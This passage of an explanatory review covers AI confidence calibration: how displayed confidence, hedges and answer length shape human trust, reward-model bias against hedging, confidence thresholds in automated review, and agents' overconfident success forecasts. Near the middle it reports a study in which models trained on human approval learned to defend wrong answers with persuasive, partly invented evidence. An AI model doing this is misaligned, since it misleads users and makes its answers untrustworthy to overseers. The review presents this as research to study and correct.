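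The reason was that trust in the AI's answers fell in the overconfident group, from 5.2 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale, although the AI was as accurate as before. Participants switched to wrong answers less often (32%, down from 41%) but failed to switch to right ones more often (80%, up from 73%). They became more sceptical of the AI's answers in general, when the ideal response would have been to take ten points off each confidence score.

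The warning may have contributed. It gave the example of an AI that claims 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, which is twice the real gap. A more exact correction, such as "when this AI states 80%, it is right 70% of the time", might have worked better, but Li and colleagues did not test one.

### Trust after a few confident errors

A normally reliable system can also become unreliable for a while. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) studied how this affects users' trust with a betting game. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and its confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then found out whether they were right. The questions had fictional premises, so participants could not know the answers or look them up.

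One group saw only normal answers. Another saw ten normal answers, then five wrong ones with confidence between 70% and 100%, and then 45 more normal ones. Here too, the confidence scores on normal answers separated right from wrong better than most real systems can, since every normal answer above 55% was right and every one below 45% was wrong.

After the five errors, participants earned about 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 cents in the group that saw no such errors. Participants who instead saw five right answers with very low confidence later earned 4.2 cents, slightly more than those who saw the errors.

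The loss lasted until the end of the game. In the last 20 questions, at least 25 questions after the errors, people who had seen the errors bet an average of 5.3 cents, while the others bet 6.8 cents. But by then the first group judged 90% of the answers correctly, close to the other group's 92%. They had largely relearned what the confidence meant but were still reluctant to bet on it.

Participants had some reason to be cautious, since a third of the first 15 answers had been confidently wrong and nobody told them that the fault was gone. When the researchers tried different numbers of errors, a single error lowered bets by about half a cent, too little to distinguish from chance, while five lowered them by 1.4 cents.

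### Weaker effects in everyday use and in competition

These three experiments made confidence prominent and gave people many questions in a row. Someone who reads a single chatbot answer may pay much less attention to its confidence score. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American AI users one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. Most versions had an indicator, such as a "high confidence" label, a confidence score of 85% or 30%, or icons for the chatbot's sources.

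Participants rated the accuracy of answers shown with high confidence at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those shown with low confidence at 3.62. The difference is small, given that the versions with percentages showed 85% for high confidence and 30% for low. The gap between right and wrong answers was the same, with right answers averaging 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, even though the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high.

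After the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected trust. This is expected, since an answer's confidence adds little once people know whether it is correct. The more serious finding is that the indicators had little effect beforehand, when people needed them.

One explanation is that people disagree about what confidence means. In interviews with eight AI users, Warren and colleagues heard several readings of a percentage:

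- the probability that the answer is right
- the share of the answer that is accurate
- how closely the answer follows its source

One interviewee thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked the answer, so she did not need to. Several people switched between interpretations of the score during the same interview. People have no reason to check an important answer if they think 85% means the AI has already checked it, but they should still check if they interpret 85% as a probability.

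However, the experiment measured participants' opinions of one answer, and they had nothing to lose by being wrong. It cannot show how many would have acted on the advice.

In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), Gor, Sung and colleagues studied people with a stronger motive to decide well. They ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and picked AI teammates from 16 systems. In one part of the game, each team agreed on an answer, saw two AI teammates' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Over 1,440 such decisions, the teams' first answers were right 43% of the time, a randomly chosen AI teammate's answers 59%, and the teams' final answers 82%.

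Confidence did not strongly predict whether a team changed its answer. One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted the reasons teams gave. Teams followed an answer that both AIs agreed on in about 55% of revisions, used their own knowledge in 35%, and cited confidence in only about 2%.

These players were right to ignore the confidence scores. When people and AIs disagreed, using confidence to choose an answer worked about as well as chance. On one question about the periodic table, one AI teammate answered "carbon" with 93% confidence, while the other gave the correct answer, nitrogen, with 87%. Different developers had built the systems, and their scores were not on a common scale. The players' behavior is therefore poor evidence that people ignore confidence in general.

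Teams learned other ways to choose. When their two AI teammates disagreed, teams picked the right one 27% of the time early on and 75% later. Agreement from an AI strongly influenced teams but could mislead them. If one AI shared the team's wrong answer and the other was right, the team kept its wrong answer 65% of the time. Serious mistakes were rare overall. By the study's count, AIs misled teams in 1.7% of the cases where the team had started with a right answer, and teams missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a right one.

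### When exaggerated confidence helps

The experiments with scripted advice suggest that confidence scores should be as accurate as possible. However, *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) reports that deliberately making accurate scores less accurate can improve how people and AI work together.

Participants answered questions with two options, such as which period a painting came from or whether a comment was sarcastic. They marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw advice presented as an AI's on the same scale, and could then adjust their position. The advice was actually the average answer of earlier participants. It was right about 80% of the time and fairly well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.074.

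In the first round of data, people changed their response after only about half of the advice. The researchers trained a model to predict these reactions and used it to find the distortion of confidence that would lead to the best final answers. If $c$ is the original confidence in the AI's preferred answer and $c'$ is the confidence that people see, the distortion has the form

$$\log\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \alpha \log\frac{c}{1-c} + \beta .$$

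$\alpha$ stretches differences in confidence and $\beta$ raises every confidence score, but the preferred answer stays the same. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, for example, 60% becomes 80%, 80% becomes 92%, and no answer has a confidence score below 73%.

New participants saw either the AI's original confidence or an exaggerated version. Exaggeration improved their final accuracy on most of the four tasks. When the researchers repeated two of the tasks with people in the United Kingdom, exaggeration raised accuracy by an average of 5.2 points, with gains of 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for city photographs.

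A short calculation explains how this can happen. Let $a$ be the AI's accuracy and $h$ the person's accuracy without help. Cases in which both are right count towards $a$ and $h$ alike, so they cancel out:

$$\Pr(\text{only the AI is right}) - \Pr(\text{only the person is right}) = a - h .$$

Someone who always followed the AI would therefore gain $a - h$ in accuracy. If that gap is large and people follow the AI's advice too rarely, anything that makes them follow it more often, including a confidence score that is too high, will improve their accuracy.

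| Study and task | Person alone | AI | Gain from always following the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vodrahalli and colleagues, paintings | 64% | 90% | 26 points |
| Vodrahalli and colleagues, city photographs | 71% | 88% | 17 points |
| Vodrahalli and colleagues, incomes | 70% | 78% | 8 points |
| Vodrahalli and colleagues, sarcasm | 73% | 78% | 5 points |
| Fregosi and colleagues, logic puzzles | 26% | 50% | 24 points |
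| Li and colleagues, city photographs | 65% | 70% | 5 points |

The two studies of city photographs used similar material, but the AI was far better than the participants in Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiment and only slightly better in Li and colleagues' experiment. Extra trust therefore helped in the first. In the second, people with calibrated advice gained about 12 points, more than twice what they would have gained by always following the AI, so they must have been choosing well between its good and bad answers. The AI's overconfidence made people less selective, which did more harm than the extra trust did good.

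People can miss out on much of the accuracy they could gain from an AI's help. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 37% of the time on their own. They knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, but after seeing its answers they were right only 50% of the time.

To choose better between the AI's answer and their own, people also need information that the AI lacks. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which people accepted the AI's recommendations more readily when its confidence was high, but made no better decisions. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for them, so a low score gave them reason to doubt its answer but did not help them find a better one.

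Vodrahalli and colleagues do not recommend their method for practical use, and they accept that it can mislead people. They did not test experts, or tasks on which people outperform the AI. An adviser that always exaggerates would be especially harmful on those tasks, because $a - h$ would be negative.

### What feedback changes

Vodrahalli and colleagues never told participants which answers were right, so participants could not find out that the confidence was exaggerated. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested what happens when people learn after every judgement whether it was correct. They asked 200 people to judge 50 answers each from an AI that claimed to identify the most common colour among moving dots. The colours were in fact equally common, so the confidence score was the only useful clue.

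Participants with an overconfident AI correctly judged 55% of its first ten answers and 87% of its last ten. By the end they did as well as those whose AI had normal confidence (86%). They accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers at first, but only 19% later.

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with an equation of the same form as the one for exaggeration. If an AI states confidence $c$, a person believes that the answer is right with probability $v$, where

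$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w \log\frac{c}{1-c} .$$

Here $b$ is the person's general trust in the AI and $w$ is how strongly they respond to differences in its confidence. After each answer, both numbers shift in proportion to the error in $v$. The average values for the overconfident AI imply that people initially thought an answer was more likely right than wrong when the AI's confidence was above about 25%. After 50 answers, this threshold rose to about 66%, fairly close to the ideal of 75%.

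The two equations together suggest that the benefit of exaggeration would not last. If the original confidence was calibrated, a person who learned to use $w = 1/\alpha$ and $b = -\beta/\alpha$ would recover it exactly and be no more persuaded than before. Vodrahalli and colleagues note that their experiment did not cover this kind of adaptation.

Learning was unusually easy in this game, however. The AI's pattern never changed, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. When the researchers reversed the pattern, so that low confidence meant a right answer, 44% of participants failed to learn it. Li and colleagues gave feedback on only ten photographs, and the fault participants had to detect was much subtler. Dhuliawala and colleagues gave feedback throughout, but the AI's behaviour changed twice without warning, so what people had learned from the errors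 no longer applied.

An AI can also persuade people who have already seen it make mistakes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), some participants learned that a model had argued for a false position four times in a row. The model still persuaded them 61% of the time if they had been unsure of their own answer. Its success rate fell to 21% only when they had been very confident.

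For many everyday questions, reliable feedback comes late or never. A person who asks a chatbot about a symptom may recover without learning whether the answer was right. This situation is closer to Li and colleagues' first experiment, in which people practised without feedback and did not notice the miscalibration, than to the games in which people learned to correct for it.

### What higher stakes might change

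The stakes in all these studies were low. Li and Steyvers paid participants one cent for each correct judgement, Dhuliawala and colleagues allowed bets of up to ten cents, and the trivia teams played for points and small prizes. People may be more careful when a mistake could harm them. Warren and colleagues found that participants trusted medical answers less than other answers, whichever indicator was shown with them, and one interviewee wanted 100% confidence before relying on an answer about a drug.

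Higher stakes also change which errors in confidence matter. For the traveller who could ring her airline, the break-even level of 87% would rise to almost 99% if the possible fee were $1,500 instead of $150. An AI that stated 80% when it should have stated 70% would do her no harm, because she would ring in either case. An AI that stated 99.5% but was right only 90% of the time would persuade her not to ring, saving her the $20 call but exposing her to an expected cost of $150. None of these experiments tested whether people respond sensibly to differences in confidence so close to certainty.

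## What do people infer when no score is shown?

Most chatbot answers come without a confidence score, so readers have to judge from the text how likely an answer is to be right. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes earlier research that found few hedges, such as "somewhat" or "possibly", in the output of language models. Without hedges, readers have to rely on other cues, such as an answer's length and fluency.

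### Comparing readers with the model

Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people can judge a model's confidence from its explanation of an answer. They used multiple-choice questions for two older models, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, and short trivia questions for GPT-4o. For each question, they recorded the model's confidence from its token probabilities and had the model explain its answer. Each of the 301 participants read 40 questions and explanations, without seeing the model's confidence, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

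The readers' estimates and the model's confidence are both probabilities for the same answers, so the usual measures apply to both. The table also includes a second experiment, in which the wording matched the model's confidence.

| Measure | Model | Model's confidence | Readers, ordinary wording | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| AUC | PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
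| AUC | GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| ECE | GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| ECE | PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| ECE | GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

Readers separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, and much less well than the models' confidence did. They also greatly overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. On trivia, the readers' expected calibration error (ECE) was only slightly higher than the model's.

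The calibration results probably exaggerate the problem in everyday use. The researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, which made the models less accurate than usual. GPT-4o was right on 63% of the selected trivia questions but 85% of the larger set they came from, so a reader who expected its usual accuracy would have been overconfident. The choice of questions does not explain the low AUC, which depends only on how readers ranked the answers. The explanations may have contributed to the low AUC. The researchers told each model which answer it had given and asked it to explain why, so the explanations were unlikely to mention doubts about the answer.

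### Wording and length

In the second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in three lengths. The shortest had about nine words and no reasoning, while the longest typically had 64 to 115 words.

Readers' estimates rose with each step in certainty, so people do understand verbal hedges. Their estimates also rose with length, but the longer text did not help them find errors. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with no reasoning at all. (Both are low partly because the researchers varied the wording regardless of the model's confidence.)

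To test the effect of wording that reflects the model's confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the estimates where the two happened to match. For GPT-3.5, this meant "not sure" for confidence up to 65%, "somewhat sure" from 65% to 75%, and "sure" above 75%. The matched wording closed roughly a third to two thirds of the gap in AUC between readers and models. With GPT-4o, readers were better calibrated than the model, which was underconfident on these questions.

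The researchers picked the cut-offs that worked best on the same data they used to measure the improvement, which makes it look larger than it would be on new data. But averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, readers of GPT-3.5's answers had an AUC of 0.65 and an ECE of 0.20, both better than with ordinary wording. A live test might produce a larger benefit, because these participants saw matched and mismatched wording mixed together and so could not learn to trust the matched wording.

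### Why better judgement did not produce better answers

After each estimate, participants in the multiple-choice experiments also answered the question themselves. They were right 51% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 45% with PaLM 2, while the models were right 52% and 47% of the time, respectively. Matched wording helped participants recognise which of the model's answers were doubtful, but it did not improve their own answers.

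As in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with displayed scores, a reason to doubt the AI's answer did not help people find a better one. Suppose the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the reader knows nothing about the subject. The other three options share the remaining probability, so switching to one of them at random is worthwhile only if

$$\frac{1-p}{3} > p, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p < \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

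The model picks whichever of the four options it gives the highest probability, which is always at least a quarter. If the model is calibrated, a reader who knows nothing about the question should keep its answer, however strongly it hedges.

Participants chose a different answer from the model 18% of the time and were right in 33% of those cases. Switching at random would have been right in about 20%, so participants did know a little, but keeping the model's answer would have been right in 39%.

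A hedge is more useful to someone who can check the answer, such as a traveller who can call her airline. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues in which first-person hedges made users less confident in the model's answers, less willing to act on them, and more accurate in their own answers. The hedges may have helped there because the study used answers to searches, and people who are searching can often look further.

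Hedges also need to appear on the answers that are wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reports an experiment in which researchers added hedges to exactly the AI outputs that were wrong. People's acceptance of wrong outputs fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct ones hardly changed. When the AI's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, 29 fell on wrong outputs and 13 on correct ones. Acceptance then fell by 16 percentage points for hedged wrong outputs and by 18 for correct outputs. Neither change was statistically significant, and there was no sign that these hedges made people more selective.

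### The same hedge in different languages

How much a hedge lowers trust also depends on the language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) first studied how models express certainty. They gave GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1 the same 7,494 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and asked the models to include a phrase expressing certainty or doubt with each answer. People then rated GPT-4o's phrases as weak, moderate or strong, and classifiers trained on those ratings labelled the Llama models' phrases.

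GPT-4o's wording broadly followed the habits of each language. Weak phrases made up 59% of its phrases in Japanese, while strong ones made up 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin. Among answers with strong wording, 11% were wrong in English and between 15% and 18% in the other languages. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when its wording was strong, but the Llama models were about as accurate with weak wording as with strong. (GPT-4o produced a usable phrase for only 29% of the English questions, so its English results may not be typical.)

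For the second part, the researchers recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. A question like "What is the capital of Kiribati?" came with only the start of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...". The person then chose either to use the AI's answer or to look up the question later. Since the answer was missing, only the wording could influence the choice.

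| Language | Chose to use the AI's answer when its wording was strong |
|---|---|
| English | 66% |
| French | 55% |
| German | 62% |
| Japanese | 79% |

The Japanese speakers relied on the AI more in Japanese than in English at every level of certainty, so they gave less weight to a hedge in Japanese than to a similar one in English.

Paying less attention to hedges can be sensible in a language where hedging is routine. Imagine two writers who are each right 80% of the time. One hedges on 10% of her right answers and 50% of her wrong ones, so her hedged answers are right 44% of the time. The other hedges on 60% of his right answers and 80% of his wrong ones, and his hedged answers are still right 75% of the time. Readers used to writers like him will give hedges less weight. Whether they should do the same with an AI depends on how often it hedges its right answers in that language.

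Rathi and colleagues estimate "overreliance risk" by multiplying the share of people who rely on strong wording by the share of strongly worded answers that are wrong. For GPT-4o, the estimate ranges from 7.5% in English to 11.7% in Japanese. The researchers did not observe these rates directly, and the two shares come from different questions. The estimate also covers only strongly worded answers, which were a minority in Japanese, so it does not show that Japanese speakers accept more wrong answers overall. Still, it suggests that developers cannot assume a hedge that works in English will have the same effect when translated.

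### Answers that replace "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian cartoon, and could always reply that they did not know. Some could also get advice from an AI. In three of the experiments, half of the participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

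| Experiment | People | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | No AI, for money | With AI, for money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 843 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 853 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Participants chose whether to ask for advice in every experiment except the last, where it appeared automatically. In experiments 2 to 4, the share of right answers when no money was at stake fell from 27.5% to 9.2% with AI advice available. In experiment 2, participants' average confidence in their own answers rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. A news report by Constantin (2026), *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, puts a fall from 44% to 3% beside these figures as if they were one result, but they come from different experiments.

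The researchers deliberately chose questions that the AI would get wrong. They used Step 3.5 Flash, which failed on these questions almost every time, and from experiment 1b onwards they showed participants its recorded answers. Only two of the 18 recorded answers were acceptable under the study's own marking scheme, so someone who copied the AI every time would have been right about 11% of the time, close to the 9.2% that participants achieved. The fall in accuracy mostly reflects how bad the advice was and does not indicate what a typical chatbot would do. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered the same questions correctly, although all three failed on the hardest one.

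Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people who chose to answer cannot have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. However, participants did not know that. The payment rule made answering worthwhile whenever the chance of being right was above 50%, so anyone who believed the AI was right three times in four had good reason to answer. That belief was wrong, but people may have formed it by using chatbots that are usually right. Nobody has tested whether mostly correct advice reduces "I don't know" responses to the same extent, and with such advice the reduction would often be an improvement.

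The experiments are better evidence that the text of a wrong answer gives people little warning. One recorded reply said a character drove a particular model of Alfa Romeo and named the actress who played her, but the car was a Toyota and the actress was someone else. Details like these may make an answer seem well informed, but the experiments did not compare detailed answers with plain ones, so simply getting an answer could have been enough to persuade people.

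Financial stakes made people somewhat more careful. In experiment 3, they asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and said "I don't know" more often. But under the payment rule, the average results in experiment 4 amount to a loss of about 39 cents over six questions with AI advice, compared with 4 cents without it.

### Do users reward unwarranted certainty?

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences is one reason explanations sound more certain than the model's confidence justifies. That would require users to prefer answers that sound certain, even when the model's confidence is low.

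In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people each rated 18 AI replies to general questions. Some replies were right, some were false, and for most participants two or four were refusals that said the AI was unable to answer. People rated false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than right ones on a five-point scale, so they noticed some of the errors. They were still more satisfied with false answers than with refusals.

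The reported averages and differences imply a satisfaction of about 3.8 for right answers, 3.0 for false ones and 1.4 for refusals. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average satisfaction from giving it is

$$3.8p + 3.0(1-p) = 3.0 + 0.8p .$$

This is more than 1.4 even when $p$ is zero. A chatbot trained only to maximise these ratings would therefore never refuse, even when it was certain to be wrong. A short explanation made rare refusals more acceptable, but raised their score only to 1.9.

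But these ratings did not carry over to people's opinion of the whole system. Participants rated systems that refused up to 22% of the time about as highly as one that always answered. A developer could therefore accept some dissatisfaction with single replies without losing users' goodwill, at least over a session of about 17 minutes. People who strongly disliked uncertainty, however, preferred the system that always answered. They were also worse at telling false answers from right ones, so a chatbot that adapted to their preference would expose them to more errors they could not detect. Refusing some questions also did not lead participants to consider a system's other answers more accurate.

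The people who gave these ratings had not acted on an answer or learned whether it was true. The traveller might be pleased with a confident "yes" about her ticket until she has to pay the $150 fee. Ratings collected after the outcome could be very different, but Nahar and colleagues did not collect any.

Reward models have a similar bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, set out how a good reward model should score answers. If $C$ is a correct answer, $I$ an incorrect one and $U$ an added expression of uncertainty, the scores $r$ should satisfy

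$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I).$$

A reward model should rank an unhedged correct answer highest and an unhedged wrong answer lowest. All five reward models tested instead scored unhedged wrong answers above wrong answers that began "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer included the hedge, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

A chatbot can seem certain simply by leaving out hedges. Rathi and colleagues report that people rely on plain statements even more than on strongly worded ones. Users may also object to doubt more than they enjoy displays of certainty. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of research on how models express doubt, describes an earlier study in which reward models scored plain statements above statements with words that stress certainty, and gave hedged statements negative scores.

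The best evidence that such preferences change what models do comes from a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues, described in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). Models trained on human approval learned to defend wrong answers with more convincing evidence, some of it invented. People approved of their answers more often, but the answers were hardly more correct. *Reward Bias Substitution* also reports that longer answers are over-represented among the answers people choose, and that training amplifies this tendency. Since length raised readers' trust without helping them find errors, such training could make answers more persuasive even if the wording sounded no more certain.

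Some evidence suggests that the problem is avoidable. The developers of several newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested had tried to remove the preference for long answers. They overcorrected, so the models penalised length and sometimes favoured a short wrong answer over a long right one, but the change shows that developers can alter what a reward model favours. Fein and colleagues also reduced the bias against hedges in all five models. Although training on human preferences can damage the calibration of token probabilities, *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* cites a 2023 study in which stated percentages became better calibrated after such training. The training may therefore affect wording and numbers differently.

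A model's wording might be overconfident even if the people who rated its training examples had no preference for certainty. Steyvers and colleagues offer another possible explanation, that once a model has written an answer, the most probable continuation is text that supports it. This fits the finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that models assign higher confidence to an answer when it appears to be their own.

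## What happens when software acts on the score?

People can overrule a confidence score, but software applies whatever rule its designers gave it. A company that uses AI to read invoices might automatically record every total the model gives with more than 95% confidence and send the others to a clerk. That cut-off is a confidence threshold, the level above which a system accepts an output without further checks. The clerk can catch only the errors that fall below it, so a miscalibrated model can do harm even if nobody sees its confidence scores.

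### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a review costs $c$ and catches every error, while an uncaught error costs $L$. If the model's confidence $q$ is the true probability that an output is right, accepting the output without review costs $(1-q)L$ on average. That is cheaper than a review when

$$(1-q)L < c, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q > 1 - \frac{c}{L}.$$

If a review costs $5 and an uncaught error costs $100, the threshold is 95%. The traveller's break-even level of 87% came from the same rule, with a $20 call and a $150 fee.

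The idea of a classifier that can decline to answer dates to Chow's work in 1970. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, Chow's rule requires knowing only whether a probability is above or below a threshold. Miscalibration therefore changes a decision only when the stated confidence and the actual accuracy fall on opposite sides of that threshold.

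The table shows what that costs for 6,000 invoices, with a threshold of 95%.

| Confidence | Actual accuracy | What the software does | Cost | Cost of doing the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 97% | Accepts all | $18,000 | $30,000 |
| 97% | 88% | Accepts all | $72,000 | $30,000 |
| 90% | 98% | Sends all to review | $30,000 | $12,000 |

If the model's 97% confidence is calibrated, the company should expect 180 errors among the 6,000 invoices, and accepting those errors costs less than reviewing every invoice. If the model is right only 88% of the time, 720 errors pass and cost $72,000. The company would have saved $42,000 by reviewing everything, but it won't know this unless somebody checks a sample of the accepted invoices.

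The last row shows underconfidence. The clerks review 6,000 invoices to find 120 errors, which wastes $18,000 and uses up their time. Suppose 1,000 more invoices, with confidence and accuracy both at 70%, join the queue, and the clerks can review only 2,000 of the 7,000. If they work in order of arrival, they catch about 120 of the 420 errors. If the queue had held only the 1,000 doubtful invoices, they would have caught 300. If they started with the least confident invoices, they would catch about 320, because this kind of underconfidence does not change how the invoices rank by confidence.

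### Reviewers who make mistakes, and errors that cost different amounts

Real reviewers miss things. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, a theoretical framework without new data, adds a probability $r_H$ that an item is still wrong after review. A review then costs $c + r_H L$ on average, and it is worth making only when

$$q < 1 - r_H - \frac{c}{L}.$$

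If 3% of invoices are still wrong after review, the threshold in the example falls from 95% to 92%. Where more than 97% of invoices are already correct, review would introduce more errors than it removed, so it would do harm even if it were free.

In practice, $r_H$ is hard to know. A clerk who sees the model's total before reading the invoice may accept it without checking, a tendency called automation bias. Lonkar therefore recommends recording how often reviewers correct errors, accept errors, and change correct outputs, rather than treating the presence of a human check as evidence of safety.

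Errors also differ in cost. Misreading a letter in a paragraph of text matters much less than turning 1,250.00 into 12,500.00, so Lonkar argues against one threshold for everything. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) makes a similar point about systems that raise alarms. Imagine that a missed hazard costs $1,000, a false alarm $50 and a review $5. The software should accept "safe" only above 99.5% confidence, but it can accept "hazard" above 90%. (Even a single threshold can produce different error rates for different groups of people, which the next section discusses.)

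High thresholds are also hard to verify. Lonkar shows that finding no errors in a sample does not prove that the error rate is zero. As a rule of thumb, $n$ correct items in a row make an error rate above $3/n$ unlikely, so about 60 correct items in a row support a threshold of 95%. If an uncaught error cost $100,000 instead of $100, the threshold would be 99.995%, and the company would need about 60,000 correct items in a row to support it.

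### A threshold that failed on new data

Companies often don't know what an error costs, so they choose a threshold from past results. They might pick the lowest threshold that kept errors among accepted items under 10%. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) tested this approach with Laya, a model built to make quick decisions and attach a probability to each. The researchers registered their plan in advance, recalibrated the model's confidence and fixed the threshold before they looked at the test data.

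The error rate among accepted decisions was 9.2% on the data used to choose the threshold but 14.0% on new data, so a company that had promised its customers an error rate below 10% would have broken that promise. The confidence was still informative, since escalating roughly the least confident third of decisions worked 6.5 percentage points better than escalating the same share at random.

Laya gave a confidence of 100% to some of the security and invoice decisions that were accepted but wrong, so no confidence threshold can catch those errors. The study concludes that an average accuracy of 86% does not make such a system safe, which is right if the damage from one security error can outweigh the savings from thousands of correct decisions.

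### Passing doubtful items to a stronger model

The reviewer can also be another model. In a cascade, a cheap model handles every item and passes those with confidence scores below a threshold to a stronger, more expensive model. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a simple version in which the stronger model never receives the first model's verdict and so cannot be influenced by it.

Cascades can work well. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) built cascades from a pool of eight models and tested them on five benchmarks. Two-model cascades were on average 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best choice of a single model, depending on the benchmark and the measure of confidence. In simulations, using more than two models usually helped only if confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) used cascades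 to grade students' work and cut costs by 49% to 81% compared with using the large model for everything. But the researchers chose the thresholds on the same data they used to measure the savings, and they note that a real system would have to choose them on separate data.

A stronger model is a poor safeguard if it makes the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested Jev, the decision model mentioned earlier, as the first stage of a cascade that judges work against a scoring rubric. The cascade keeps the verdicts Jev is most confident in and escalates the rest to a stronger model. Jev's confidence was somewhat informative on six of seven sets of judgements, with an AUC between 0.57 and 0.70. But the errors it shared with the stronger model were most common where Jev was most confident, and made up 81% to 93% of its errors there. Escalating those verdicts would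 have corrected few of them.

Suppose the second model corrects a fraction $d$ of the first model's errors and adds none of its own. Escalating an item then saves $d(1-q)L$ on average, so it is worthwhile only when

$$q < 1 - \frac{c}{dL}.$$

At the invoice costs above, the threshold falls from 95% to 67% if the second model corrects 15% of errors. A call to a model usually costs far less than $5, so escalation may still save money. But agreement between the two models is not strong evidence that a total is right.

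### Agents that forecast their own success

An AI agent works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a code editor. Its confidence score can apply to the whole task, and software could use that score to decide whether to start the task, stop it early or accept the finished work.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested all three uses on 100 programming tasks, most of which need changes to several files. Three models attempted the tasks. A second copy of the same model then estimated the probability of success at different points:

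- Before the task, it could read the task description and the existing code but not change or run anything.
- During the task, it saw the agent's work so far, at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through.
- After the task, it reviewed the finished code without seeing any test results. In one version, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
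|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast before the task | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the task, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the task, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Gemini 3 Pro had the largest gap between forecast and actual success after the task, predicting a 77% success rate but succeeding 22% of the time. The forecasts were also a poor guide to which work was good. After an ordinary review, their AUC was between 0.51 and 0.58, hardly better than chance. Software that accepted all code with a forecast of at least 70% would have let through 72% of the failures.

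Forecasts made before the task had slightly higher AUCs, between 0.53 and 0.64, although the models had less information. With only 100 tasks, the difference could be due to chance, but it was in the same direction for all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code raises the reviewing model's confidence. In one case, the forecast before the task was 45% because the model lacked the exact name of a browser setting. When the model was given the finished code, its forecast rose to 82%, but the code failed.

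The agents' forecasts of success fell during the task by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the drop doesn't show that the agents were recognizing trouble. Claude Opus 4.5 even became underconfident. A rule that stopped agents when their confidence dropped would have ended tasks that were going to succeed as well as ones that were going to fail.

### Why looking for bugs helped

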